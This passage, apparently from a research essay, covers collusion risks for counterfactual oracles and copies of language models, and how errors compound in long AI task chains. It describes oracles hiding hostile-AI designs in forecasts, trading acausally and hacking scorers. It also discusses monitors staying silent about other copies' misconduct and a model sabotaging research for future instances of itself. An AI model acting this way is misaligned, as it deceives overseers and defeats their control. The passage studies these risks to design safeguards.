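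Even a single oracle might try this if it suspects that others exist. cousin_it imagined an oracle that, when asked about tomorrow's weather, responds with a message that persuades people to reward all oracles, hoping that any others will do the same. Since this depends on what the oracle doesn't know, cousin_it thought it could happen early in the development of oracles. Armstrong replied that the message would have to produce a hostile AI before the episode ended, which he considered fairly unlikely at first. He also wrote that oracles capable of such reasoning would not automatically collude. Whether they did would depend on how they make decisions, what earns them rewards, and what precautions people take.

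One precaution is to round the answers. A ten-digit forecast can carry about 33 bits of information, but rounding it to two digits leaves fewer than seven. This doesn't work for a long written answer.

Rubi and Johannes say a safe oracle here would be "consequence-blind". It would follow what they call a lonely causal decision theory. The causal part makes it ignore acausal bargains, and the lonely part makes it ignore its influence on other agents, including the people who read its predictions.

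Two oracles could reach the same bad result even if neither cared about rewards. Suppose one predicts share prices, the other predicts crop yields, and each describes a world in which it gives no answer. The numbers in both forecasts happen to encode the same hostile AI. In the world that the crop oracle predicts, people read the share-price forecast and build the AI, which then makes the harvests match the crop forecast. The share-price forecast comes true in the same way. This is an extreme case of the fixed points that oracles can reach by predicting one another, and oracles that ignore acausal bargains can still reach it. But accuracy alone doesn't favour this pair of forecasts over a harmless pair.

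### How a message relay could fail

The relay that cousin_it proposed, in which overlapping predictions carry news back from the distant future, has a simpler weakness. If a hostile AI takes over in the predicted world, it can write the message in place of the people who had promised to, and an honest oracle will accurately predict what the AI writes.

Armstrong showed that a similar danger exists even if people ask only for a number. The hostile AI can make the number match the oracle's prediction, or seize the scoring system and award full marks. In exchange, the oracle gives an answer that leads people to build a hostile AI sooner. Suppose people start a new oracle every day, each predicts two days ahead, and a hostile AI will appear on day 10 unless something speeds it up:

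1. The oracle of day 9 predicts day 11. If an erasure hides its answer, the AI that appears on day 10 can reward it. It therefore gives an answer that will make people build a hostile AI on day 9 if they read it.
2. The oracle of day 8 predicts day 10. If an erasure hides its answer, people will probably still read the next day's answer and build the AI on day 9, in time to reward the oracle of day 8. It therefore gives an answer that will make them build one on day 8.
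3. The oracle of day 7 can count on the AI of day 8, and so on back to day 0.

For this to happen, several things have to be true:

- A hostile AI would appear within some oracle's prediction period even if every oracle were honest.
- It could take control and reward the oracle before the episode ended. An answer that only makes a hostile AI more likely years later earns the oracle nothing.
- The oracle can foresee all this, and its answer has room for something that would make people build the AI.
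- The prediction periods overlap, and people go on consulting oracles after an erasure.
- The hostile AI is willing to pay for a benefit in a world that is not its own.

Dai identified the last condition, which is that the hostile AI must reward the oracle even though it gained nothing from the oracle's answer. The AI that gives the reward exists in a world where nobody read the answer, and the benefit goes to another AI, in the world where people did read it. Dai compared this to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about a stranger who can predict people perfectly. He tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have paid $10,000 to anyone he predicted would hand over $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average, but after tails, paying just loses $100. The hostile AI has to be the kind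 of agent that would still hand over the $100, while the oracle needs only ordinary causal reasoning. That may not be much to ask of the AI, because changing one number could take it almost no effort.

Armstrong at first believed that the relay could only hasten the arrival of a hostile AI, not create one. cousin_it then asked whether two oracles with separate erasures could create one by cooperating, and Armstrong agreed that they could if they traded acausally. If such collusion works, the first condition is unnecessary.

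cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers at all. Dai found this "too categorical", since such an oracle might still be the best option available if the conditions were unlikely enough, and cousin_it accepted the point.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, describes a similar idea. Whoever ends up in power, human or AI, could reward past AIs that helped them, and could do so with few resources. An AI might therefore favour whoever it expects to win, even if they never contact it. Dai's condition isn't needed here, because the winner rewards help it actually received. But the AI must care about rewards that arrive long after its task is over, which an episodic objective rules out. Redwood Research calls this possibility plausible but quite uncertain.

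### Breaking the chain

One of several remedies Armstrong suggested is to have each oracle predict a world in which an erasure hides its own answer and every other oracle answer published before its prediction period ends. The oracle of day 7 then describes a world where nobody reads the answers of days 8 and 9, so no hostile AI exists by day 9 to reward it. Joint erasure also stops oracles from trading hidden designs, because nobody reads either answer when the other is scored.

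It is hard to include every oracle in a joint erasure. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warned that if different groups don't use the same random draw, their oracles will learn from each other's published answers. An oracle that isn't sure the erasures are joint might still choose its answer on the chance that they are separate.

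cousin_it proposed a pause instead. Whenever an erasure hides an N-day prediction, people stop using oracles for N days. This extends Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against repeating an erased question to all other questions. If people ask one seven-day question a day and 1% of the answers are erased, they work for 100 days on average before each seven-day pause, so they lose less than 7% of their time. They could compensate their clients from "erasure insurance", which would be cheap because erasures are rare. A pause doesn't help against oracles that answer at the same moment, so those still need a shared erasure.

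Shorter prediction periods give a hostile AI less time to appear and act. If there is a 1% chance that one appears in a given month, the chance that it appears in a particular ten-minute period is about one in 430,000. It would then have to take over and reward the oracle within those ten minutes. Armstrong thought this was a reason to allow longer answers from oracles that predict less far ahead. But such an oracle can't predict a year of research. cousin_it considered a stricter rule that nobody may ask an oracle anything while another oracle's prediction period is running. It would require worldwide coordination, and the safety of today's answers would depend on people obeying the rule tomorrow, when they would be tempted to break it.

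People could also agree on a date that no prediction may cross. Nothing that happens after that date could then influence an oracle before it. If the first of every month were such a date, no message could travel back by more than a month. An oracle could look four weeks ahead on the 2nd but only a day or so on the 30th. The agreement would have to cover everyone, because a single firm whose predictions crossed the date would let messages travel back past it.

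These measures stop messages from passing between oracles, but a hostile AI that appears by itself within a single prediction period can still influence that prediction. Armstrong considered it best to prevent hostile AIs altogether. He suggested that people with some control over which kinds of AI might emerge could try to ensure that none would make sacrifices for benefits in other worlds.

Armstrong also proposed shutting an oracle down, without reward, as soon as a hostile takeover seems likely. The hostile AI would then have to defeat a shutdown system that people had designed for the oracle and could test in advance. He combined this with a reward that accumulates over a year of predictions, counts for less the later it comes, and becomes final only at the end.

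If each month's reward counts half as much as the previous month's, an AI that takes over after six months can affect only about 1.5% of the oracle's total possible reward. If honest predictions earn 90% of the maximum, the AI can add at most 0.15 percentage points to the oracle's total, whereas the oracle would lose all its reward if it were shut down. Even a 0.2% risk of shutdown would outweigh the gain from helping the AI. This argument fails if the AI can rewrite the earlier scores or promise more than the normal maximum.

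### Limiting the influence of each answer

One contest entrant accepted that a hostile AI might write some of the predicted messages, and tried to limit the influence of those messages with differential privacy, a method that lets people publish statistics from medical records without exposing individual patients. A program adds random noise to each statistic, so changing one record barely alters the probability of any published figure.

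The oracle in this scheme supplies 100 messages that people might write after an erasure, and a hostile AI has written ten of them. Nobody reads the messages. A simple program counts how many sound panicked, say, and adds noise to the count. If changing one message multiplies the probability of any given result by between 0.99 and 1.01, changing ten multiplies it by between

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10

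The hostile AI can therefore make any result at most about 10% more likely.

This limit is so strict that the count becomes useless. If each step away from the true count makes a result 1.01 times less likely, the average error is about 100, which is also the highest the true count can be. The entrant also mentioned a looser limit, under which the ten messages together can at most double the probability of a result, giving the hostile AI one bit of influence. The average error is then about 14, which is small enough to distinguish 20 panicked messages from 80. Collecting more messages wouldn't help, because if a hostile AI wrote a tenth of 1,000 messages, the noise would have to be ten times larger too.

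Dai objected that the method would rule out many desirable uses of counterfactual oracles, including all his own entries, and that counting panicked messages didn't seem very useful. The entrant agreed that enough noise to make the full list safe would scramble it completely. People could instead ask for future share prices and look for a trading strategy that would make money even if some of the forecasts were false.

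A later comment gave an example that needs no noise. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI appears in the next month and takes over the messages. People ask only whether the predicted chance that a line of research will pay off is above 20%. The AI can shift the predicted chance by about one percentage point, so it can change the answer only when the true chance without a hostile AI is between about 19% and 21%.

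According to the comment, such a question at most doubles the expected chance of a hostile AI before the next question. But a limit on each question doesn't keep a series of them safe, since six doublings would turn 1% into 64%. The real increase would probably be far smaller, because reaching 64% would require the true chance to be close to the threshold every time.

### What training selects for

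The arguments about collusion and relays assume an oracle that wants as much reward as possible and describe how it could get it. In the dispute over nested queries, Christiano objected that training may not produce such an oracle. His example of reasoning from rewards alone was the reassuring argument that a model won't manipulate people because manipulation isn't rewarded. His objection therefore applies to Armstrong and O'Rourke's case for safety as well as to the fears about collusion.

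Suppose, as Christiano did, that developers choose the model that would have predicted the outcomes of past erasures most accurately. Consider three candidates. The first always gives its best estimate. The second hides the design of a hostile AI in the last digits of its estimates. No such AI has ever changed an outcome in the records, so the hidden design only adds errors, and developers would choose the first model over the second. The third gives its best estimate until it detects that a hostile AI is about to emerge, and only then hides a design, so it does exactly as well as the first on past data.

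Selecting for past accuracy therefore gives good reason to expect no collusion under conditions like those in the records. It doesn't rule out the third candidate, though developers might hope that training favours the first candidate because it is simpler.

Dai asked whether the techniques developers use to help models cope with new situations would make a difference. Christiano doubted it, but he saw a possible exception if a model makes random choices in its internal reasoning and training reinforces the choices that lead to smaller errors than expected. Such training might produce something closer to the reward-seeking oracle Armstrong had in mind.

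In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Christiano also said that gradient descent wouldn't train an oracle to hack its scorer. But if an oracle did so anyway and gave itself a perfect score, training would stop correcting it.

### Goals that outlast an episode

Oracles that answer in sequence can collude more easily if they care about later episodes. The same discussion includes a long exchange about whether training would produce such oracles. Christiano argued that Ofer's algorithm, which scrambles any model that fails an episode, isn't episodic in his sense, because it in effect optimises performance over the whole run. He said that most commonly used algorithms are known to come close to optimising each episode separately.

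Dai asked how anyone could recognise an episodic algorithm without running it. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether models that raise their own future rewards are more likely to emerge under the algorithm. Under Ofer's algorithm they clearly are, since no other models last.

Hubinger worried that ordinary training could produce a far-sighted oracle, and he described population-based training as a more direct route to one. In this method, developers train many models side by side, copy the most successful and drop the rest. If they judge success over many episodes, they directly reward models that plan across episodes.

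Dai expected gradient descent to remove far-sightedness because an update based on the current episode ignores later gains. If an oracle gave up 0.02 points in this episode to gain 0.10 in the next, the update would count only the loss. If some of the model's parameters control how far ahead it looks, training should keep adjusting them until the model no longer looks past the current episode.

Hubinger pointed out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a discount factor makes later rewards within an episode count for less. No such factor applies between episodes, because rewards in later episodes aren't supposed to count at all. But if the system's actions in one episode can affect the next, it may keep applying the discount it has learned to rewards in the next episode. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward five steps into the next episode would count for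 at least half as much as one at the end of the current episode.

Dai replied that developers could set the discount factor to zero, which should suit an oracle that gives one answer per episode. He added that training could go wrong in so many other ways that researchers should look for a general solution. His argument about gradient descent also has a gap, because training can correct a far-sighted oracle only in episodes where it could trade present accuracy for future gains. In other episodes, it does just as well as a short-sighted one.

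Developers can also train AI systems to be short-sighted. In episode 43 of Filan's podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher David Lindner discusses Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Training rewards an action based on whether a person judges that it seems like a good idea in general, not on what it leads to later. The system can therefore benefit from human foresight without learning long-term schemes to exploit its rewards.

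Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that this method could produce a system that cares only about the return on its current action. Such a system could hardly take over the world in one action, and would have little opportunity to conspire with its later actions. But according to the post, this is little reassurance, because the arguments that collusion would be difficult are very fragile.

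### Copies of a language model

Companies now run many copies of the same language model at once, and may use one copy to monitor another. Whether the copies cooperate could depend on why they behave well in training. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as a model working out what its grader rewards and acting accordingly. The model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to protect another goal, such as gaining influence later. Two copies that each want approval for their own work can easily become rivals, whereas two copies with the same long-term goal have a reason to help each other.

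*Fitness-Seekers* predicts that a monitor of the first kind would report another copy's misconduct, because staying silent would risk its reward for no benefit. It could stay silent if the other copy offered to reward it after a takeover, or if the misconduct were so subtle that people wouldn't reward a report of it. A model whose main goal is to stay in use might also stay silent, because developers who discovered the misconduct could withdraw every copy.

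The post defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. By that definition, Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles are in the same episode if people score their halves together, even if they run on separate machines. An oracle that optimizes only for reward in its current episode could still collude with the other.

There is some evidence that models can favour their future copies. The AI researcher Alex Meinke mentions a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards and aimed to sabotage research on preventing this, to make things easier for future instances of itself. Meinke regards this as mild evidence that a model can come to value reward in general, not just its own reward in the current episode. Bengio described more direct evidence of cooperation in 2026, from incidents in which agents worked together towards goals nobody had given them. But agents that can communicate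 can cooperate without the kind of reasoning that Armstrong attributed to isolated oracles.

Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary communication. As an example of how an accidental trait can spread, it cites a period when xAI's model Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. A harmful goal could spread the same way if one copy of a model wrote it into a memory file, a chat channel or shared code that other copies later read. This could happen even if every copy started out pursuing only its own task.

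Redwood Research recommends limiting channels that people can't read, paraphrasing some of the messages between copies, and using monitors that keep no memory between checks. It also proposes a new kind of safety test, in which researchers would let an attacker control a small, perhaps random, share of a model's actions and see whether the attacker could cause a failure elsewhere. This test would not assume that every copy is hostile.

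## How errors build up along a chain, and what checking each step buys

An oracle with no reason to collude can still be wrong, and in a series of questions, one wrong answer can ruin everything that depends on it. If each answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 answers in a row are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An oracle that looks almost perfect on single questions therefore fails on nearly two out of three chains of this length.

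Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the longest chain that succeeds with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With 99% accuracy, a chain of 69 steps has an even chance of success. With 99.9% accuracy, it can have 693 steps. The improvement would barely show on a test of single questions, but it makes the chain ten times as long.

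People can also ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong. If the answers are independent, the probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Each step is then right about 99.97% of the time and the whole chain about 97% of the time, for three times the cost.

Another option is to have someone review every answer. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a step is right with probability r, and the check catches and corrects a fraction v of its errors, the probability of failure at that step falls to (1 − r)(1 − v). For 100 steps at 99% accuracy, the options compare like this:

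| Check at each step | Errors left per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| A reviewer who catches half the errors | 0.5% | 61% |
| A reviewer who catches 90% of them | 0.1% | 90% |
| A majority of three independent answers | 0.03% | 97% |

The last column assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Even if they aren't, adding up the remaining risk at each step gives an upper limit on the chance that the chain fails. With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, that limit is 100 × 0.1% = 10%.

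These figures are also based on the assumption that every mistake ruins the final result, which isn't true of some schemes. In Dai's debate loop, a bad prediction may waste a round, but the next prediction can still expose a weakness in the candidate's plan.

### When the voters share a mistake

Voting works because independent voters rarely make the same mistake, but copies of a language model often do. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes this to shared training data, similar prompts and models influencing one another's answers, which can lead many of them to the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

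*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models the problem as a hidden failure that changes every voter's error rate at once. Suppose one question in 200 is misleading, and each copy gets 90% of those questions and 0.55% of the ordinary ones wrong, so its overall accuracy is still 99%. A majority of three is then right 99.5% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 61% of the time, instead of the 97% expected if the copies' errors were independent.

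Using nine voters leaves the chain's success rate at 61%, because the larger vote removes nearly all the scattered errors but gets almost every misleading question wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves more generally that adding members can make a committee's error rate arbitrarily small if their errors are independent, but that the rate levels off above zero if the errors are correlated.

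### Mistakes that stay in view

Errors at different steps may also be related, because a model that can see its earlier mistakes may be more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

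Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the test got the first total right. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors carried forward can't alone explain the fall.

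To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. This may be because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

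Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning had trained these models to get results rather than continue a pattern, and because the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

The researchers also told models to recheck the total each turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecking filled up their context windows, and their accuracy later fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. For models that didn't reason at length, hiding all but the most recent turns worked better than rechecking, but this was possible only because the task requires just the latest total.

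Dai proposes that each question in a sequence should come with a full record of the earlier ones. The record shows the oracle what people have already read, but any mistakes in it could make the next answer worse. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes the same danger in ordinary conversations, where models rely too heavily on their past responses and carry errors from one turn to the next.

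### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did not show the model the whole history of earlier moves. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, the company behind the work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that advanced reasoning models had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

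Meyerson and colleagues treated every move as a separate question:

1. A fresh call to the model supplies the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move left the smallest disk alone, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.
2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting positions.
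3. A program discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format.
4. The program keeps collecting replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It passes the winning positions on to the next call.

If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is first to lead by k votes is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time. A program that accepted the first reply at every step would have practically no chance of completing a million steps. Requiring a lead of two votes at each step raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

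The real run solved the puzzle without error. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle with twice as many steps costs slightly more than twice as much. Asking for several moves per call would cost far more, because a reply counts towards the right answer only if every move in it is correct. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and expected it to cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered.

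Even on this uniform task, errors were not fully independent. One move took 18 votes. In the published wrong replies for that move, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk of a pile for the top one. Discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced such shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (short pieces of text) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

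Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped only slightly on their running totals. It may have helped less than in Meyerson's work because their voters answered without reasoning first and all saw the same history, including its mistakes, while Meyerson's voters worked through the move in writing and saw only the current position.

The million-step result depends on a task that people already knew how to split into steps. People supplied the strategy, each move had one right answer, and the program could count votes by looking for exact matches. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. They call it an open question whether important problems can be split this finely.

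In a smaller experiment, models proposed ways to split a multiplication problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This goes further than using a breakdown supplied by people, but multiplication has exact answers and well-known methods. Ten good suggestions for the next step in a research programme might all be different, and the most common one might just be the most obvious.

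### Conversations and long edits

People rarely give an AI a problem in such neat pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the facts arrive one at a time. In one of its problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to say when he will have 60. A simulated user first asks how long the boy will need to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals the numbers over several messages.

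Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when they received a problem in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the same pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explained little of the drop. The models' best attempts became 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models often guessed the missing facts, proposed a solution too early, and then stuck to it.

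Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Reasoning may protect a model from copying old arithmetic errors, but these models wrote longer replies, which left more room for unfounded assumptions. Repeating all the earlier facts in each new message recovered only part of the loss. For an iterated scheme, this suggests collecting what people have learned into one complete question and putting it to a fresh copy of the model.

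Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think performance drops because models misread what the user wants, not because they lose ability. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding greatly reduces the drop.

The problem has persisted in newer models, though later tests have found smaller losses. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The questions required combining several facts. Splitting a question over several messages reduced the average score by 17% when the models worked from memory, and by 11.7% when they could search a collection of documents using everything the user had said so far. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 39%, because the tasks and most of the models were different.

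Later turns can also undo correct work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changes to a program's requirements. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and further rounds rarely restored it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score on real patients' questions fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for the next, though this may be because follow-up questions are harder to answer.

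Starting a fresh session for each step removes old conversations from view, but not errors in the work itself. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields. Each edit was exactly reversible. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing out correct answers.

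After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, which often lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits.

These failures did not follow the simple compounding formula. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content in the first pair of edits. If it had lost the same proportion in each of ten pairs, 56% would have remained, but 71.5% did. This may be partly because large failures were concentrated in some documents, since 45% of GPT-5.4's runs never had one. Results after two edits also did not reliably predict results after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 each preserved about 91% after the first pair, but ended at 48% and 64%.

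Models have improved quickly since the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which preserved only 14.7% of the content, so models newer than GPT-5.4 may well outperform it. Python programming was the only field where most models already succeeded, with 17 of the 19 making almost no errors.

### Steps that a machine can check

A reviewer needs some way to recognise an error. Asking a model to check itself takes the fewest resources, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that without outside evidence, self-checking doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. The survey discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the errors they do make are deeper and harder for them to correct. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites evidence that agents are worse at detecting their own errors than errors from elsewhere.

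Checking a long record afterwards is difficult too. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find the first mistake in records of agents at work. Their accuracy was about 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the records. The first mistake in a chain matters most because people have to go back to it and redo everything that followed.

Mathematics has a much better check. People or AIs can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program then checks whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The program rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks. It does in practice what Christiano's hypothetical filter for a hostile AI's proofs was supposed to do.

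In 2026, AI systems used this check on major results. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, included a Lean version, completed the day after its models found the proof. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, with a Lean version, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

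A check that catches every error sets v to 1 in the formula for reviewers, so the length of the chain no longer affects its reliability. Suppose an AI gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right half the time. Without checks, the whole proof is correct with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If Lean tests each step and the AI tries again after every failure, errors add time but don't accumulate. The AI needs about 2,000 attempts on average, provided its attempts are independent.

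Lean doesn't check whether a valid step leads anywhere useful, so an AI may still spend a long time on a dead end. People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can usually read a statement and its definitions much faster than a long proof.

Many questions can't be settled by formal proof but aren't just matters of opinion. *DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes tasks with a complete check, such as running a program against tests, from those with a partial check and those with no outside check at all. Research judgements often have no outside check when people make them, even if the answer eventually becomes known.

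Suppose the team looking for a jet-engine alloy gets a first predicted report containing a computer model that underestimates how much heat makes cracks grow. The second report uses this model to choose an alloy, and the third plans the furnace test. Each report follows sensibly from the one before, so the team may find nothing wrong until a real sample cracks.

If a project depends on ten such judgements and each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. A reviewer who catches half the errors raises this to 60%. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule of verifying each answer before asking the next question would do better, but the alloy would need an 18-month test before the next question. Having a trusted AI vet a more capable one is quicker, but people need to know what share of the errors the trusted AI catches.

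### When answers become training data

A model's errors can also spread through training if developers use its answers to train the next model. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the best-known warning about this, from Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. They found that when models learn indiscriminately from other models' output, rare events disappear from their own output and their behaviour becomes narrower, an effect known as model collapse.

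Rare facts can disappear by chance, even if each model copies the last one faithfully. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model mentions it at the same rate in the 1,000 documents it writes to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the fact. The successor then cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the successor's output.

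In a reply the same year, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers can avoid this by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. Later work mostly supports them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that fully replacing real data with generated data leads to collapse in a simple statistical case, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

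How much real data is enough depends on the model and on what counts as collapse. In one example in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, drifted away from the truth with 10% fresh data in each round but stayed stable with 90%. *Context Collapse* describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. A model that stops improving need not get steadily worse, so this result is compatible with the more hopeful findings. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers define collapse differently and that generated data is now central to developing language models.

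Developers can filter out bad answers before training on them. This is easy for proofs written in Lean, which rejects invalid ones. But a filter can also make the data less varied. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that developers who select generated data by comparing it with a small, unrepresentative sample can trigger the model collapse they wanted to prevent. A set of valid proofs could still lack variety if they all used the same few methods.

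A counterfactual oracle gets real data from every erasure, because its hidden answer could not have affected the outcome. With a 1% chance of erasure, though, only about one round in 100 provides such data. In a repeated scheme such as Dai's, the people who write the real text after an erasure have also read the oracle's earlier predictions. If they repeat a mistake from those predictions, the oracle will learn it as a correct prediction of what people write.
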